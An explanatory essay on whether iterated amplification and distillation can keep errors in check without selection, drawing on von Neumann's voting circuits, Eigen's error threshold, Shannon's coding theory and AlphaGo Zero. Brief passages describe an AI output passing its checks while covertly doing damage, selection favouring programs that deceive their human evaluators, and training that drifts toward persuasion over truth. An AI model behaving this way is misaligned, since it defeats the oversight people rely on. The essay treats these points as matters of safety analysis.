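# Can iterated amplification and distillation correct a learned system's errors without selection?

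## What is being asked, and the terms it needs

Iterated amplification is a way of training a machine-learning model on tasks that are too hard for a person to do, or even to judge. Paul Christiano, then a researcher at OpenAI, proposed it, and it is often called IDA, for iterated distillation and amplification. A person (or a fixed procedure) answers a hard question with the help of several copies of the current model. The developers then train a new model to give those answers directly, and repeat the process with the new model as the helper. The developers hope that many rounds will turn a weak model into a strong one that still answers as the person would want.

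Every step of IDA can introduce errors. A copy of the model can make a mistake, the person can combine the copies' answers badly, and the new model can learn the combined answers inexactly. Copying DNA also introduces errors, but organisms with harmful mutations tend to leave fewer descendants. IDA as Christiano described it does not produce many models and discard the ones that fail. Whether it can still keep its errors in check depends a good deal on what counts as selection.

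### One round, with a deck of cards

Suppose a machine shuffles 64 cards in exactly the same way every time, and a model can already predict where a card ends up after four shuffles. To find where the card in position 5 ends up after eight, someone asks one copy of the model where position 5 goes after four shuffles, and it answers 12. They then ask another copy where position 12 goes after four shuffles, and it answers 40, which is the answer for eight. They train a new model on many such questions and answers so that it can answer eight-shuffle questions in one go, and the next round can reach sixteen. *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) used the mathematical version of this problem, powers of a permutation, as a test task.

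*Amplification* means combining several calls to a model, often with a human or a fixed procedure, to get better answers than one call gives. *Distillation* means training a model to give directly the answers that a slower or larger process produced. The *overseer* is whatever produces the training targets in a round, which in the card example is the splitting rule together with two copies of the model. Christiano and colleagues write $\mathrm{Amplify}^H(X)$ for a human expert $H$ working with copies of a model $X$. An explanatory post, *Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, compresses the scheme into one line, which the developers repeat:

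$$A \leftarrow \mathrm{Distill}(\mathrm{Amplify}(H, A))$$

The human $H$ stays the same from round to round, so the overseer gets stronger only because the helper $A$ does. In the simplest variant, which *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) calls imitative amplification, the new model learns to imitate the amplified answers.

The intended uses are very different from the card example. OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018) gives the example of defending a computer network. A person might split the task into attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and ways the two could interact, then keep splitting until the questions are as small as whether one line in a log file looks suspicious. The person never has to judge the whole defence. They do have to split questions sensibly and answer the smallest ones, and the splitting has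 to help at least a little. Christiano and colleagues think ten copies that together do 10% better than one copy are still worth learning from.

What the new model learns from is the weak point. In the 2018 experiments distillation was ordinary supervised learning, in which training adjusts the model's parameters $\theta$ to lower a loss. In its standard form the loss is

$$L(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{Q}\left[\log p_\theta(A \mid Q)\right],$$

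where $Q$ is a question, $A$ is the overseer's answer to it, and $p_\theta(A \mid Q)$ is the probability that the new model gives that same answer. The correct answer appears nowhere in the formula. If the first copy had answered 13 instead of 12, the second copy would have followed position 13 quite correctly to the wrong place, say 7, and the new model would have reached its lowest loss by answering 7. Christiano and colleagues are open about this. They have no external measure of a good answer, only the standard implicit in how the human combines the parts. (AlphaGo Zero, DeepMind's Go program, runs a similar loop, but there the results of games enter the training.)

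### How mistakes add up

Let $e$ be the probability that a single call goes wrong, and suppose an answer needs $n$ calls, all of them right. If the mistakes are independent, all $n$ calls succeed with probability $(1-e)^n$, so the chance of at least one mistake is

$$1-(1-e)^n.$$

With $e$ = 1%, the chance of failure is 1 − 0.904, or 9.6%, over ten calls and 1 − 0.366, or 63.4%, over a hundred. The chance of success drops below one half at 69 calls, a figure that *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) also gives. *When Can LLM Reasoning Reliably Reuse Intermediate Results?* (2026) proves that the chance of success over $n$ calls is never more than $\exp(-en)$. So halving the error rate roughly doubles the number of calls that can be made with the same chance of success.

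Distillation does not remove the errors that build up over many steps. In the card example, suppose the first model gets 1% of single-shuffle questions wrong, and each new model copies its targets perfectly, mistakes included, and adds none of its own. After six doublings, one call answers a 64-shuffle question, but that answer still depends on 64 single-shuffle answers. About 47% of such answers are therefore wrong, ignoring the rare mistakes that cancel out. Christiano and colleagues observed a mild form of this. The amplified system was slightly less accurate on questions one level deeper than the model was at the level below, because it needed several right answers from the model to get one right itself. The model always trailed the system it was learning to imitate.

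The formula assumes that mistakes are independent and that no one can repair them. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, accepts the algebra and asks whether those assumptions hold for systems that people use. Sometimes they clearly don't. *APIFlow-Bench* (2026) measures how AI agents cope with long chains of dependent software tasks. GPT-5.5 passed 94.9% of the tasks when given them individually, so the formula predicts success on about 35% of 20-task chains. It succeeded on 72.7%. Part of that gap comes from the grading, because a chain run can skip some intermediate checks that an individual task has to pass. The result is therefore more useful as evidence against the exact curve than as a measure of the agents' skill. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) also challenges the formula, arguing that most words in a text follow almost automatically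 from the ones before and that the risk of error is concentrated in a small number of key choices. If so, the exponent should be the number of key choices, which may grow much more slowly than the length of the text.

For IDA, the assumption about repair matters most. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* includes a small model of repair. At each step, an error enters a clean run with probability $q$. A run that already contains an error recovers with probability $r$ or fails permanently with probability $b$. Survival over long runs depends mainly on $r$. When models learn from their predecessors' answers, it is not obvious what would make them recover from errors.

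### What counts as selection

In evolution, error correction comes from selection. Selection broadly means generating variants and keeping some of them according to a test, but the word covers arrangements that have little in common.

One is the *outside test*, a check whose result does not depend on the model's own opinion, such as the result of a game, a proof checker, or survival in an environment. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, gives the example of STaR, in which a model writes out many lines of reasoning, the developers keep those that reach the correct answer, and the model trains on them. Another survey, *Self-Improvement of Large Language Models* (2026), includes the use of outside verifiers and teacher models in "self"-improvement, so a system described that way may have improved because of an answer key.

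*Internal comparison* means choosing among a model's outputs using its own votes, judgments or consistency checks. Voting among copies is the simplest kind. The first IDA experiments included something like internal comparison. In Christiano and colleagues' shortest-path task, a fixed procedure collects two candidates for the first step of a route through a network and looks up whether each is next to the starting point. If both are, it asks copies of the model how far each candidate is from the destination and keeps the nearer one. The lookup is a very small outside test, because the network's actual connections determine the result. The comparison of distances relies on the model's own answers. The experiment therefore included selection among candidate answers, even though it had no external reward.

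The arrangement closest to biology is the *differential survival of whole models*. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, works out a version in which AI programs design their successors and humans decide how much computing power each program's descendants get. That allocation plays the part of fitness. Harris uses the Price equation, a standard result of evolutionary theory about how the average $\bar z$ of any trait changes in one generation. Take the trait to be accuracy:

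$$\Delta \bar z = \mathrm{Cov}\left(\frac{f}{\bar f},\, z\right) + \sum_n x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}\,(z'_n - z_n)$$

Here $f$ is fitness and $\bar f$ its average, $x_n^{\mathrm{sel}}$ is the share of type $n$ after selection, and $z'_n$ is the average trait among the offspring of type $n$. The covariance is the change from accurate types leaving more offspring, and the sum is the change from offspring differing from their parents. When the trait is fitness itself, biologists expect the sum to be negative because most mutations are harmful, so the covariance has to make up the loss.

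In a single line of models, each trained on its predecessor's amplified answers, the covariance is zero because only one model exists at a time. All the improvement must therefore come from the sum, so each model has to be better than its parent, or at least no worse. Amplification is supposed to bring that about, but the general mathematics doesn't guarantee it. Harris points out that fitness along an unbranched line of descent can follow any sequence, including one that falls to zero.

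Survival also does not automatically remove the errors one cares about. Harris shows that if deceiving human evaluators adds to a program's fitness on top of real ability, selection favours both deception and ability. Harris tentatively advises allocating computing power by performance on well-defined tasks rather than by human judgment.

### A dispute about the boundary

Some theorists would say that IDA contains selection whether or not anyone discards a model. Arthur (2026), in *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection*, gives three conditions for a system to undergo cumulative selection. Its features vary randomly over time; some of its states last longer than others; and the persistence of its current state resembles that of its recent ones. The conditions mention no population and no reproduction. Arthur illustrates them with a combination lock of 23 letter wheels. Someone who spins all the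 wheels once a second should expect to wait about $10^{25}$ years for a given phrase. Someone who leaves each wheel alone once it shows the right letter needs about ten minutes. There is only ever one lock. (If the correct wheels slip too often, the search becomes effectively random again, and Arthur calls the critical rate of slipping the error threshold.)

Arthur does not count a stack of finer and finer sieves as cumulative selection, because it sorts beads by size but produces no new variation. It would fit the looser definition in *On the Difference between Physics and Biology* (2017), where selection is any filtering of a random collection by some criterion. Arthur does include the training of neural networks by stochastic gradient descent, the usual method, which repeatedly nudges the parameters in the direction that lowers the loss. Parameters change less the closer they are to the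 optimum, so good values persist. Arthur grants the objection that these nudges are directed rather than random, but replies that including biased search does little harm, since selective breeding also controls variation.

On this account, every distillation step is a case of selection, so IDA without selection is a contradiction in terms. But gradient descent on the distillation loss preserves parameters whose outputs match the overseer's, whether or not the overseer is right.

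Other authors define selection more narrowly. Arthur cites the philosopher Elliott Sober for the opposing view that natural selection applies only to populations. Thomas, Hamant and colleagues (2026), in *Selection for Function, Persistence, and Darwinian Evolution*, accept selection by persistence without reproduction, but only where several configurations exist side by side. Successive states of one system do not qualify, which would rule out both the lock and a single network in training. A related debate is whether adaptation needs selection at all. Gabora and Steel (2021) claimed that networks of self-sustaining chemical reactions can accumulate beneficial changes without birth, death or selection, and Zachar (2024) replied to them.

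These definitions give different answers to the opening question. If selection means the survival of whole models, IDA avoids it by design, and the only open question is whether errors stay low. If selection means what Arthur means, the answer is no, and no experiment is needed. The most important version of the question is whether amplification can correct errors when internal comparison is unlimited but nothing outside the overseer and the model tests the answers. Banning internal comparison as well would be too strict, because an overseer who could not compare two answers would have almost no way to notice that one was wrong.

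### Errors that differ in kind

Internal comparison catches some kinds of error better than others. An *independent error* is one that a single copy or sample makes and others probably do not. If each copy errs independently 1% of the time, two copies err together on one question in 10,000, so disagreement between them exposes most of the mistakes.

A *shared error* is one that most copies make in the same way. Shared errors are a natural risk in IDA because the copies all come from the same model. If the card model has learned a wrong destination for position 12, a hundred copies will all report it, and their agreement will look like confirmation. In distillation, the right answer can still be the most common target if an overseer's mistakes on a question vary between attempts, but it never appears as a target if the overseer makes the same mistake every time.

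*Deliberately harmful errors* are outputs that pass the available checks and do damage the checks do not cover. Eliezer Yudkowsky gives an example in *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, a 2018 exchange with Christiano on the Machine Intelligence Research Institute's site. If a powerful AI writes a program to solve a Rubik's Cube, anyone can run it and see that it works, but it is much harder to establish that the program does not also manipulate the computer's memory to send cellphone signals. An error rate measured on ordinary questions is weak evidence about such errors, because the harmful cases may be few and far from random. Yudkowsky thought that an exact imitation of a trustworthy human would avoid the problem, but that an inexact one might quickly lose this protection. Christiano replied that perfect imitation was implausible and that the plan did not rely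 on it. A smarter overseer would examine the weaker model's internal workings, and other techniques would look for situations in which the model was likely to behave badly, though he called both of these hard problems.

A single error rate therefore says too little about any system that is supposed to correct itself, whether it is a noisy circuit, a Go program or a language model learning from its own answers. It also matters whether a correction draws on something the model already had, as a vote does, or brings in a fact from outside, as a proof checker does. For each case there are four things to find out:

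1. What errors arise?
2. What removes them?
3. Where does the correcting information come from?
4. Which errors survive?

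## Noisy circuits and replicating molecules: correction by redundancy and by selection

Two older results are exact enough to compare with IDA. In 1956 the mathematician John von Neumann showed how to build a reliable computer out of unreliable parts, using spare copies and votes. In 1971 the chemist Manfred Eigen worked out the maximum length at which selection can preserve a self-copying molecule. In both results, errors stay bounded however long the process runs if the error rate is below a threshold, but the original information disappears if the rate is above it.

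### Three copies and a vote

Von Neumann's *Probabilistic Logics* begins its treatment of error with a memory cell that keeps a bit by feeding its output back into its input. On each cycle the cell flips the bit with probability $\varepsilon$. If $\rho_s$ is the probability that the bit is right after $s$ cycles, then

$$\rho_s - \tfrac12 = (1-2\varepsilon)^s\left(\rho_0 - \tfrac12\right).$$

With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, a bit that starts out correct has only a 57% chance of being correct after 100 cycles. In the long run the chance falls to one half, so the cell's content no longer depends on what was stored there. Von Neumann thought this loss of relevance was a bigger problem than the occasional wrong answer.

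Von Neumann's remedy was to run three copies of a circuit and feed their outputs into a majority gate, which outputs whatever value at least two of its inputs have. Suppose each copy is wrong with probability $e$, independently of the others. The majority is wrong if exactly two copies are wrong, which can happen in three ways, or if all three are:

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3 = 3e^2 - 2e^3.$$

If three copies of a circuit make errors independently, a majority vote among them reduces an error rate of 10% to 2.8%, and 1% to 0.03%. If each copy is wrong more than half the time, the vote increases the error rate, for example from 60% to 65%.

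The majority gate is an unreliable part too. Say it gives the opposite of the correct output with probability $\varepsilon$. The final answer is then wrong if the copies were mostly wrong and the gate worked, or if they were mostly right and the gate failed:

$$e' = \varepsilon + (1-2\varepsilon)(3e^2-2e^3).$$

The error on a single output wire can't fall below $\varepsilon$, because the last gate can fail, but it can get close. With $\varepsilon$ = 1% and copies that start at 10% error, repeated voting lowers the error to 3.7%, then 1.4%, then 1.06%, and it levels off at 1.03%.

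To find the threshold, set $e' = e$. One solution is always $e = \tfrac12$, and dividing it out leaves

$$(1-2\varepsilon)e^2 - (1-2\varepsilon)e + \varepsilon = 0,$$

which has a solution below one half only if $\varepsilon < \tfrac16$. With noisier gates, any starting error rate drifts to one half, just as in the memory cell.

The 1/6 figure applies to a gate whose three inputs should agree. Gates that do the computing have inputs that can correctly differ, and a single wrong input may spoil their output. Von Neumann's explicit construction handles both kinds of gate and works only for $\varepsilon$ below 0.73%. It also roughly triples the number of parts for each layer of gates, so a circuit 20 layers deep grows by a factor of about 3.5 billion. Von Neumann called the procedure impractical.

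The low limit came from the construction, and later work removed it. *Noise threshold for universality of 2-input gates* (Unger, 2007) recounts that Hajek and Weller established a threshold of exactly 1/6 for formulas with three-input gates. Formulas are circuits in which each gate's output goes to only one place. For two-input gates, Unger proved that the threshold for formulas is $(3-\sqrt7)/4$, about 8.9%, and conjectured that it holds for circuits in general. *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities* (Sun, 2025) considers votes with more inputs. A five-input majority gate can fail up to 23% of the time before voting stops helping. With enough copies, voting can reduce any error rate below one half almost to the gate's own error rate.

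### Keeping the copies independent

To get below $\varepsilon$, von Neumann replaced each wire with a bundle of wires and read the bundle as a 1 if nearly all of them were on. Errors grow with each computation, because the wrong wires in two input bundles roughly add up in the output. A restoring stage therefore follows each computing stage. In it, many majority gates each take three wires from the bundle, and a fraction $\alpha$ of wrong wires becomes about $3\alpha^2-2\alpha^3$. *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) treats this alternation of computing and correcting as the hallmark of von Neumann's method. The method also needs far fewer parts than repeated tripling. According to Gacs (1989), in *Self correcting two dimensional arrays*, replacing $N$ reliable parts takes on the order of $N \log N$ unreliable ones.

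One detail of the restoring stage matters a good deal for IDA. To keep the bundle the same size, each majority gate's output splits into three wires, which always agree, whether right or wrong. If all three went into the same gate at the next stage, that gate's vote couldn't correct an error. Von Neumann therefore put a scrambler between stages, a fixed jumble of wires that sends the three to different gates. He didn't specify the jumble but thought most complicated ones would work.

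Voting therefore removes independent flips, and the correcting information lies in the spare copies. Voting does not correct mistakes in the design. If the original circuit diagram has a wrong connection, all three copies have it and the vote is unanimous. Von Neumann acknowledged that independent failures were the simpler assumption and that failures that depend on each other were more realistic.

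A language model that picks its words partly at random fits the circuit picture quite well. Different samples can fail in different places, so voting among copies is an obvious thing to try. But the model's parameters correspond to the circuit diagram, so every copy shares any mistake in them. The nearest thing to a scrambler is to make the copies take different routes. In the card example, a model that has learned every number of shuffles up to seven can get to eight as four plus four or as three plus five. The two routes use different stored facts, so a single wrong fact won't necessarily spoil both.

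Voting can tolerate more errors in the model's answers than in a circuit's wires, because the model's wrong answers can differ from each other. A wire carries only a 0 or a 1, so all wrong wires agree. But a question about 64 cards has 63 wrong answers, so if 40% of the samples are right and the rest are scattered among the wrong answers, the right answer easily gets the most votes.

### The longest sequence that selection can preserve

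*Selforganization of Matter and the Evolution of Biological Macromolecules* (Eigen, 1971) studies a population of molecules that copy themselves. In the simplest version, each molecule is a string of $L$ sites, and one sequence, the master, copies itself $s$ times as fast as any other. The copying process gets each site right with probability $q$, so a whole copy is perfect with probability $q^L$. Molecules disappear at random at whatever rate keeps the population size constant.

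Let $x$ be the master's share of the population. Each master molecule yields perfect copies at rate $sq^L$, while the average molecule yields copies of any kind at rate $sx + (1-x)$. The share holds steady when the two are equal, which gives

$$x = \frac{s\,q^L - 1}{s-1}.$$

(This ignores the rare mutants that mutate back.) The share is positive only if $q^L > 1/s$. Taking logarithms gives the maximum length:

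$$L_{\max} = \frac{\ln s}{-\ln q} \approx \frac{\ln s}{1-q}.$$

With $s$ = 10 and an error rate $1-q$ of 0.01, this comes to 2.303/0.01, or about 230 sites. At 100 sites, 30% of the population has the master sequence. At 200 sites it is under 4%, and at 230 the master sequence has disappeared, although it still copies itself ten times as fast as its rivals. Raising the advantage $s$ helps little, because the limit depends only on its logarithm. Doubling $s$ to 20 adds 69 sites, while halving the copying error doubles the limit to 460. If $s$ is 2, the limit is 69, which is also the number of calls at which a chain with 1% errors becomes more likely to fail than to succeed. The two numbers match because both mark the length at which the chance of having no errors falls to one half.

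Real organisms follow the rule at least roughly. *Hypercycle*, an introduction to one of Eigen's later ideas, gives the size of a genome as about the inverse of its mutation rate per site. It also explains Eigen's paradox, which is that accurate copying needs elaborate machinery, that machinery needs long instructions, and long instructions need accurate copying.

Part of the answer is that selection preserves what a molecule does, and many sequences can do the same thing. If a fraction $\lambda$ of copying errors is harmless, the effective error rate falls to $(1-\lambda)(1-q)$, and the limit rises. Szilágyi, Kun and Szathmáry (2014), in *Local Neutral Networks Help Maintain Inaccurately Replicating Ribozymes*, estimated the effect for RNA molecules, using their folded shape as a stand-in for function. The hairpin ribozyme, an RNA that works as an enzyme, tolerates 4.2% errors per site if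 its exact sequence has to survive and 14.4% if only its shape does. By this measure, all 305 functional RNAs they examined could persist with 99% accurate copying. The measure somewhat overestimates tolerance, because some errors impair function without changing the shape.

The correcting information here comes from the environment, which determines how fast each variant multiplies. Selection leaves harmless mutations in place, along with a steady population of slightly damaged copies around the master sequence. Eigen saw some value in this variation, because a population that copied itself perfectly could never improve, and evolution is fastest when copying accuracy is only just above the minimum.

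In the Price equation, selection contributed nothing to a single line of models. Eigen's formula gives a worse result, because without rival variants, copying errors eventually destroy a sequence of any length. In that case $s$ is 1, so its logarithm and the maximum length are both zero.

Distillation differs from molecular replication because the new model learns again from examples instead of copying parameters one at a time, and many different parameter settings give the same answers. A network that learns the general rule behind its training examples may even become more accurate than the examples, if the mistakes in them are scattered. Copying a molecule cannot correct errors in this way. Substituting a network's parameter count for $L$ therefore wouldn't show how many errors the network can tolerate. In both cases, though, strong selection is a poor substitute for accurate copying.

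### Correcting copies without selecting organisms

Cells also reduce errors directly, without any organism having to die. The enzyme that builds a new DNA strand checks whether the latest base pairs properly with the old strand and cuts it out if it doesn't. Other enzymes check the finished double strand for mismatches and repair the new strand. In Eigen's formula, proofreading raises $q$. If it lowers the error rate from 1% to 0.01%, the limit for $s$ = 10 rises from 230 sites to about 23,000.

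These repairs take their information from the old strand, so proofreading can only restore what that strand has. A mutation already there looks correct, and the enzymes preserve it. Selection still has to deal with inherited mutations and with new ones that slip through, including mutations in the genes for the proofreading enzymes. Selection also had to produce those enzymes. A research seminar abstract, Imperial College London's *The evolution of non-equilibrium error-correction in biology*, suggests that this may have been easier than it looks, because selection for fast copying is enough to produce error correction. One reason could be that a wrongly inserted base delays the addition of the next one, an effect that Szilágyi and colleagues also mention.

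Developers using IDA can do something close to proofreading by comparing the new model's answers with the overseer's and training until they match. This corrects errors in distillation but preserves the overseer's own errors, just as a proofreading enzyme preserves an old mutation.

### Redundancy has to come before the noise

Claude Shannon had already worked out in general terms when a receiver can repair a message. In an example from *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948), a source sends 1,000 binary digits a second and noise flips 1% of them. The receiver gets 919 bits of information a second rather than 990, because it doesn't know which digits are wrong, and that uncertainty reduces the information received by 0.081 bits per digit.

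Shannon proved that every noisy channel has a capacity, and that a sender who transmits below it can make the error rate as small as desired. The sender does this by adding redundancy, extra digits that depend on the message, before transmission. The receiver can't add it afterwards, because copying a garbled message also copies its errors. If a message was sent without redundancy, someone who has seen the original must supply the missing information to repair it. In Shannon's example, this takes at least 81 bits for every second of transmission.

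DNA could in principle use such a code. A cell with suitable machinery could store check digits next to its genes and undo nearly every mutation. It could even leave one randomly chosen mutation uncorrected so that evolution could continue. Selection would have far fewer harmful mutations to remove, but the code would not help distinguish good mutations from bad ones.

In IDA, how well redundancy corrects an error depends largely on when the error enters. Sampling randomness enters after training, so repeated samples can help correct the errors it causes, but they can't correct an error they all share.

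Shannon also pointed out that messages often contain redundancy that nobody added on purpose. English is about half redundant, so a reader can correct many wrong letters from context. Tasks can have this redundancy too. In the card example, two cards can't end up in the same place. If the model sends both position 5 and position 31 to position 12, at least one answer must be wrong, and any destination that no card reaches is a clue to the correction. An overseer who knew this rule could catch errors that all the copies share. The amount of such structure in a task may well matter more than the number of copies the overseer can consult.

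### What a closed training loop can gain

People sometimes argue that a model can't improve by training on its own output, because processing information never creates any. The theorem behind this is the data-processing inequality. It uses mutual information, written $I(X;Y)$, which measures in bits how much knowing $Y$ reduces one's uncertainty about $X$. If $Z$ depends on $X$ only through $Y$, then, as Sun states it,

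$$I(X;Z) \le I(X;Y).$$

Let $X$ be the facts about the world, $Y$ everything that goes into the training loop, and $Z$ the model that comes out after many rounds. If nothing else enters the loop, $Z$ has no more information about $X$ than $Y$ does. Random numbers used in sampling don't change this, since they are independent of $X$. But $Y$ includes the human overseer, so an IDA model can learn new things from the human, up to the limit of the information the human and the first model hold between them.

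The inequality doesn't limit accuracy in the same way. Suppose there are three copies of a bit, each wrong 10% of the time. One copy carries 0.53 bits of information about the true value, and the three together carry 0.86. Their majority vote carries 0.82, so voting loses some information, which is consistent with the inequality. Yet the vote is wrong only 2.8% of the time, which makes it more useful than any single copy.

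Computation can do much more than voting. A complete and correct list of where each card goes in one shuffle determines where each card ends up after 64 repeats of the same shuffle. By Shannon's measure, a model that has learned the list already has all the information about the result of the 64 shuffles, even if it can't give that result in a single call. Mutual information doesn't measure how much work it takes to find an answer. For example, the product of two large primes determines both primes, but finding them can be extremely hard.

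The argument against self-training fails in mathematics and in games with known rules, where axioms or rules that fit on a few pages settle every answer that follows from them. A closed loop that has them could in principle become very accurate without learning any new facts. Even a proof checker, which is an outside test, supplies very little information in Shannon's sense, and is valuable because it computes reliably. But on an empirical question, such as the melting point of a new compound, if the model and the overseer both have the wrong value and nothing else they know conflicts with it, more thinking won't correct it.

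A stronger version of the inequality measures how fast information disappears when every step is noisy. If a gate flips its output with probability $\varepsilon$, at most a fraction $(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ of the information gets through. With $\varepsilon$ = 1%, that is 96% per gate and less than 2% after 100 gates in series. Parallel paths can make up for this loss. Sun presents a theorem by Evans and Schulman that deep circuits can stay reliable only if $k(1-2\varepsilon)^2$ is greater than 1, where $k$ is the number of inputs per gate. These numbers don't apply to rounds of distillation, because training errors are not independent flips of single bits. Theorists have proved that some self-training loops degenerate, but those proofs depend on their own assumptions about training.

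### A slow test over a fast learner

Even if a closed loop could in principle do well, something has to keep it working towards the right goal. The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Evolution as Backstop for Reinforcement Learning* that many successful systems learn at two levels. The inner learner is fast and uses data efficiently, but it optimises a stand-in for the real goal that can be wrong. The outer test, such as death or bankruptcy, is slow and wasteful, but its result depends on what happened in the real world. Gwern sees the outer test as a backstop that keeps the inner learner's mistakes from growing forever.

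To show how slow the outer test is, Gwern imagines running a company in which the only feedback is whether it goes bankrupt. Its staff make billions of decisions over the years and get one bit of feedback on all of them at the end. They can't tell whether the wrong accountant sank the company, or the research budget, or the city they chose for the headquarters. The only general solution is to run many companies and let good decisions accumulate among the survivors. Settling a billion independent yes-or-no decisions this way takes at least a billion bits of feedback, even if every bankruptcy were perfectly informative.

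Inner learners can be far more efficient. Gwern's example is PILCO, a program that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. PILCO can learn to balance a pole on a moving cart in about ten attempts, while standard reinforcement learning may struggle to do so in 10,000. But if the program's model or reward is wrong, it will reach the wrong result just as efficiently.

A 2018 DeepMind experiment with a capture-the-flag video game combined the two levels. Thirty agents learned from events within each game, such as capturing a flag, and each agent had its own internal scheme for rewarding those events. After each set of matches, the developers replaced agents that won less often with mutated copies of agents that won more often. An agent could score many points and still lose because it neglected its team. Selection on wins could remove reward schemes that encouraged this, while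 the agents learned most of the details of play from their internal rewards.

Selection of this kind needs reliable copying as well as a good test. Gwern points out that companies vary and die but can't clone themselves, and thinks this is why the average company has hardly become more efficient in 50 years, apart from gains due to new technology. Cultures are an even weaker case, because they seldom die out and they change quickly, so whatever selection there is goes into removing new errors. Cultures are therefore close to Eigen's threshold, with a small $s$ and a high error rate. Trained networks fit the argument much better than companies, since developers can copy them exactly.

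In IDA, distillation is the inner learner and optimises agreement with the overseer. Nothing in the loop corresponds to bankruptcy. If the human tends to prefer persuasive answers to true ones, every round trains the model towards persuasion. Because the same human takes part in every round, IDA stays closer to human judgment than a chain of models copying one another would, but only to a limited extent, since on hard questions the human relies on what the copies report.

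Gwern's argument gives a good reason to think that a misguided inner learner will stay misguided without an outer test, but it doesn't show that the inner learner must be misguided in the first place. The outer test can also miss faults. A company can stay solvent by cheating its customers, much as Harris found that selection can favour AI programs that deceive their evaluators. And the argument doesn't settle how often the outer test is needed. People learn and plan for decades while natural selection, as Gwern puts it, plays no role at "runtime". How long a trained model could go between tests depends on how quickly errors build up from round to round and how many of them each test removes, and experiments would have to measure both.

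## AlphaGo Zero and the dispute over an outside score

In 2017 DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo Zero went from random play to superhuman strength in three days. Christiano has pointed to it as a model of amplification. He and his colleagues describe amplification as closely related to *expert iteration*, in which a slow search improves on a fast network's judgment and the network then learns to imitate the search. AlphaGo Zero also learned from the results of its games, and in 2018 Yudkowsky and Christiano disagreed about whether amplification could work without an outside score of this kind.

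### The loop, step by step

*Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, by Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, describes a single neural network with parameters $\theta$. Given a board position $s$, the network outputs $(p, v) = f_\theta(s)$, where $p$ is a list of probabilities, one for each possible move, and $v$ estimates whether the player to move will win, on a scale from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win.

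The program doesn't simply play the move with the highest $p$. It first runs a tree search, which explores possible continuations 1,600 times and takes about 0.4 seconds. Each run starts from the current position and at every step follows the move $a$ with the highest value of

$$Q(s,a) + U(s,a), \qquad U(s,a) \propto \frac{P(s,a)}{1+N(s,a)}.$$

Here $Q$ is the average evaluation of the positions the search has reached through that move, $P$ is the probability the network gave the move, and $N$ is the number of times the search has tried it. Early runs therefore follow moves the network gave high probability, and later runs increasingly follow moves that have led to good positions. When a run reaches a new position, the network evaluates it and the search updates the averages along the path. Finally, the search converts its visit counts into new move probabilities, $\pi$, which usually favour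 much stronger moves than $p$ does. This search is the amplification step, a fixed procedure that combines up to 1,600 calls to the network.

AlphaGo Zero plays a whole game against itself in this way. The rules then determine the winner, and the program labels every position in the game with $z$, which is +1 if the player to move went on to win and −1 if not. Training adjusts the parameters to lower the loss

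$$l = (z-v)^2 - \pi^\top \log p + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2.$$

The first term pulls the value estimate towards the actual result. The second is the distillation term, which training lowers by moving $p$ closer to $\pi$. The third keeps the parameters small so that the network doesn't just memorise its training games. The new network then guides the next round of searches.

Most of the information from outside the model enters through $(z-v)^2$, because the winner depends on the final board and the rules, whatever the network estimated. A little also enters through $\pi$, because the search uses the rules to work out which moves are legal and what position each leads to. If a run reaches the end of a game, the search also uses the real score instead of $v$, which matters near the end of a game and hardly at all in the opening.

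The rules determined $z$ in every game except those AlphaGo Zero resigned. To save computation, it resigned games that looked lost, and its own estimate then determined $z$. The developers turned resignation off in 10% of games and used those games to set the resignation threshold, so that fewer than 5% of resignations were in games the program could have won. Checking the program's estimate against the rules in a sample of games was enough to make the estimate usable in the rest.

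AlphaGo Zero also used selection among whole models. After every 1,000 training steps, the newest network played 400 games against the best one so far, and replaced it in generating games only if it won more than 55% of them. This contest was not essential, since AlphaZero, a successor that learned chess and shogi as well as Go, dropped it and always used the latest network. AlphaZero kept the outside score. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (2017) describes scoring each final position as a loss, a draw or a win according to the rules of the game.

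### Without the game's result

Suppose the developers replaced $z$ with the search's own estimate, the average of $v$ over the positions it explored. If the network wrongly rated every position as a win for Black, every search would also return a win for Black. The network's prediction would match the target, so the first term of the loss would be zero and training would never correct the mistake.

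A small model shows how much difference a few real results make. Suppose $v$ overrates Black by $b$ in every unfinished position, and a share $m$ of the search's runs reach a finished game, which the rules score correctly. The target is then wrong by $(1-m)b$. If each new network learns its targets perfectly, the error after $k$ rounds is

$$b_k = (1-m)^k\, b.$$

If $m$ is zero, the error never shrinks. If $m$ is 5%, 36% of the error remains after 20 rounds and 0.6% after 100. If the target were the game's result, a single round would remove the error.

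Real errors are less uniform than this. If the network's mistakes are scattered, averaging over many positions cancels most of them. But the search explores moves with high estimates more often, so it tends to reach positions that the network overrates, and some errors could grow.

A system can therefore learn from its own later estimates as long as true results enter somewhere and spread backwards. Value iteration works this way, and *The Surprising Effectiveness of Approximate Value Iteration in Self-Play* (2026) reports good results with an approximate version. One attraction is speed, because AlphaZero's search probabilities are available as soon as a search ends, while its value target has to wait for the end of the game. *Targeted Search Control in AlphaZero for Effective Policy Improvement* (2023) adds that independent value targets are scarce, which can slow learning, since a 200-move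 game gives 200 sets of search probabilities but only one result.

The outside score doesn't have to supply much data. AlphaGo Zero played 4.9 million games in its first three days, and at one bit each, the results total about 0.6 megabytes. The score still arrives far more often than the bankruptcies in Gwern's two-level argument.

### The results of 2017

After 36 hours of training, AlphaGo Zero was stronger than AlphaGo Lee, the version that had beaten the champion Lee Sedol 4–1 in March 2016. After 72 hours it beat AlphaGo Lee 100–0. A second run, with a larger network, lasted 40 days and 29 million games. The resulting program won 89 of 100 games against AlphaGo Master, which had learned partly from human games and had beaten top professionals 60–0 online.

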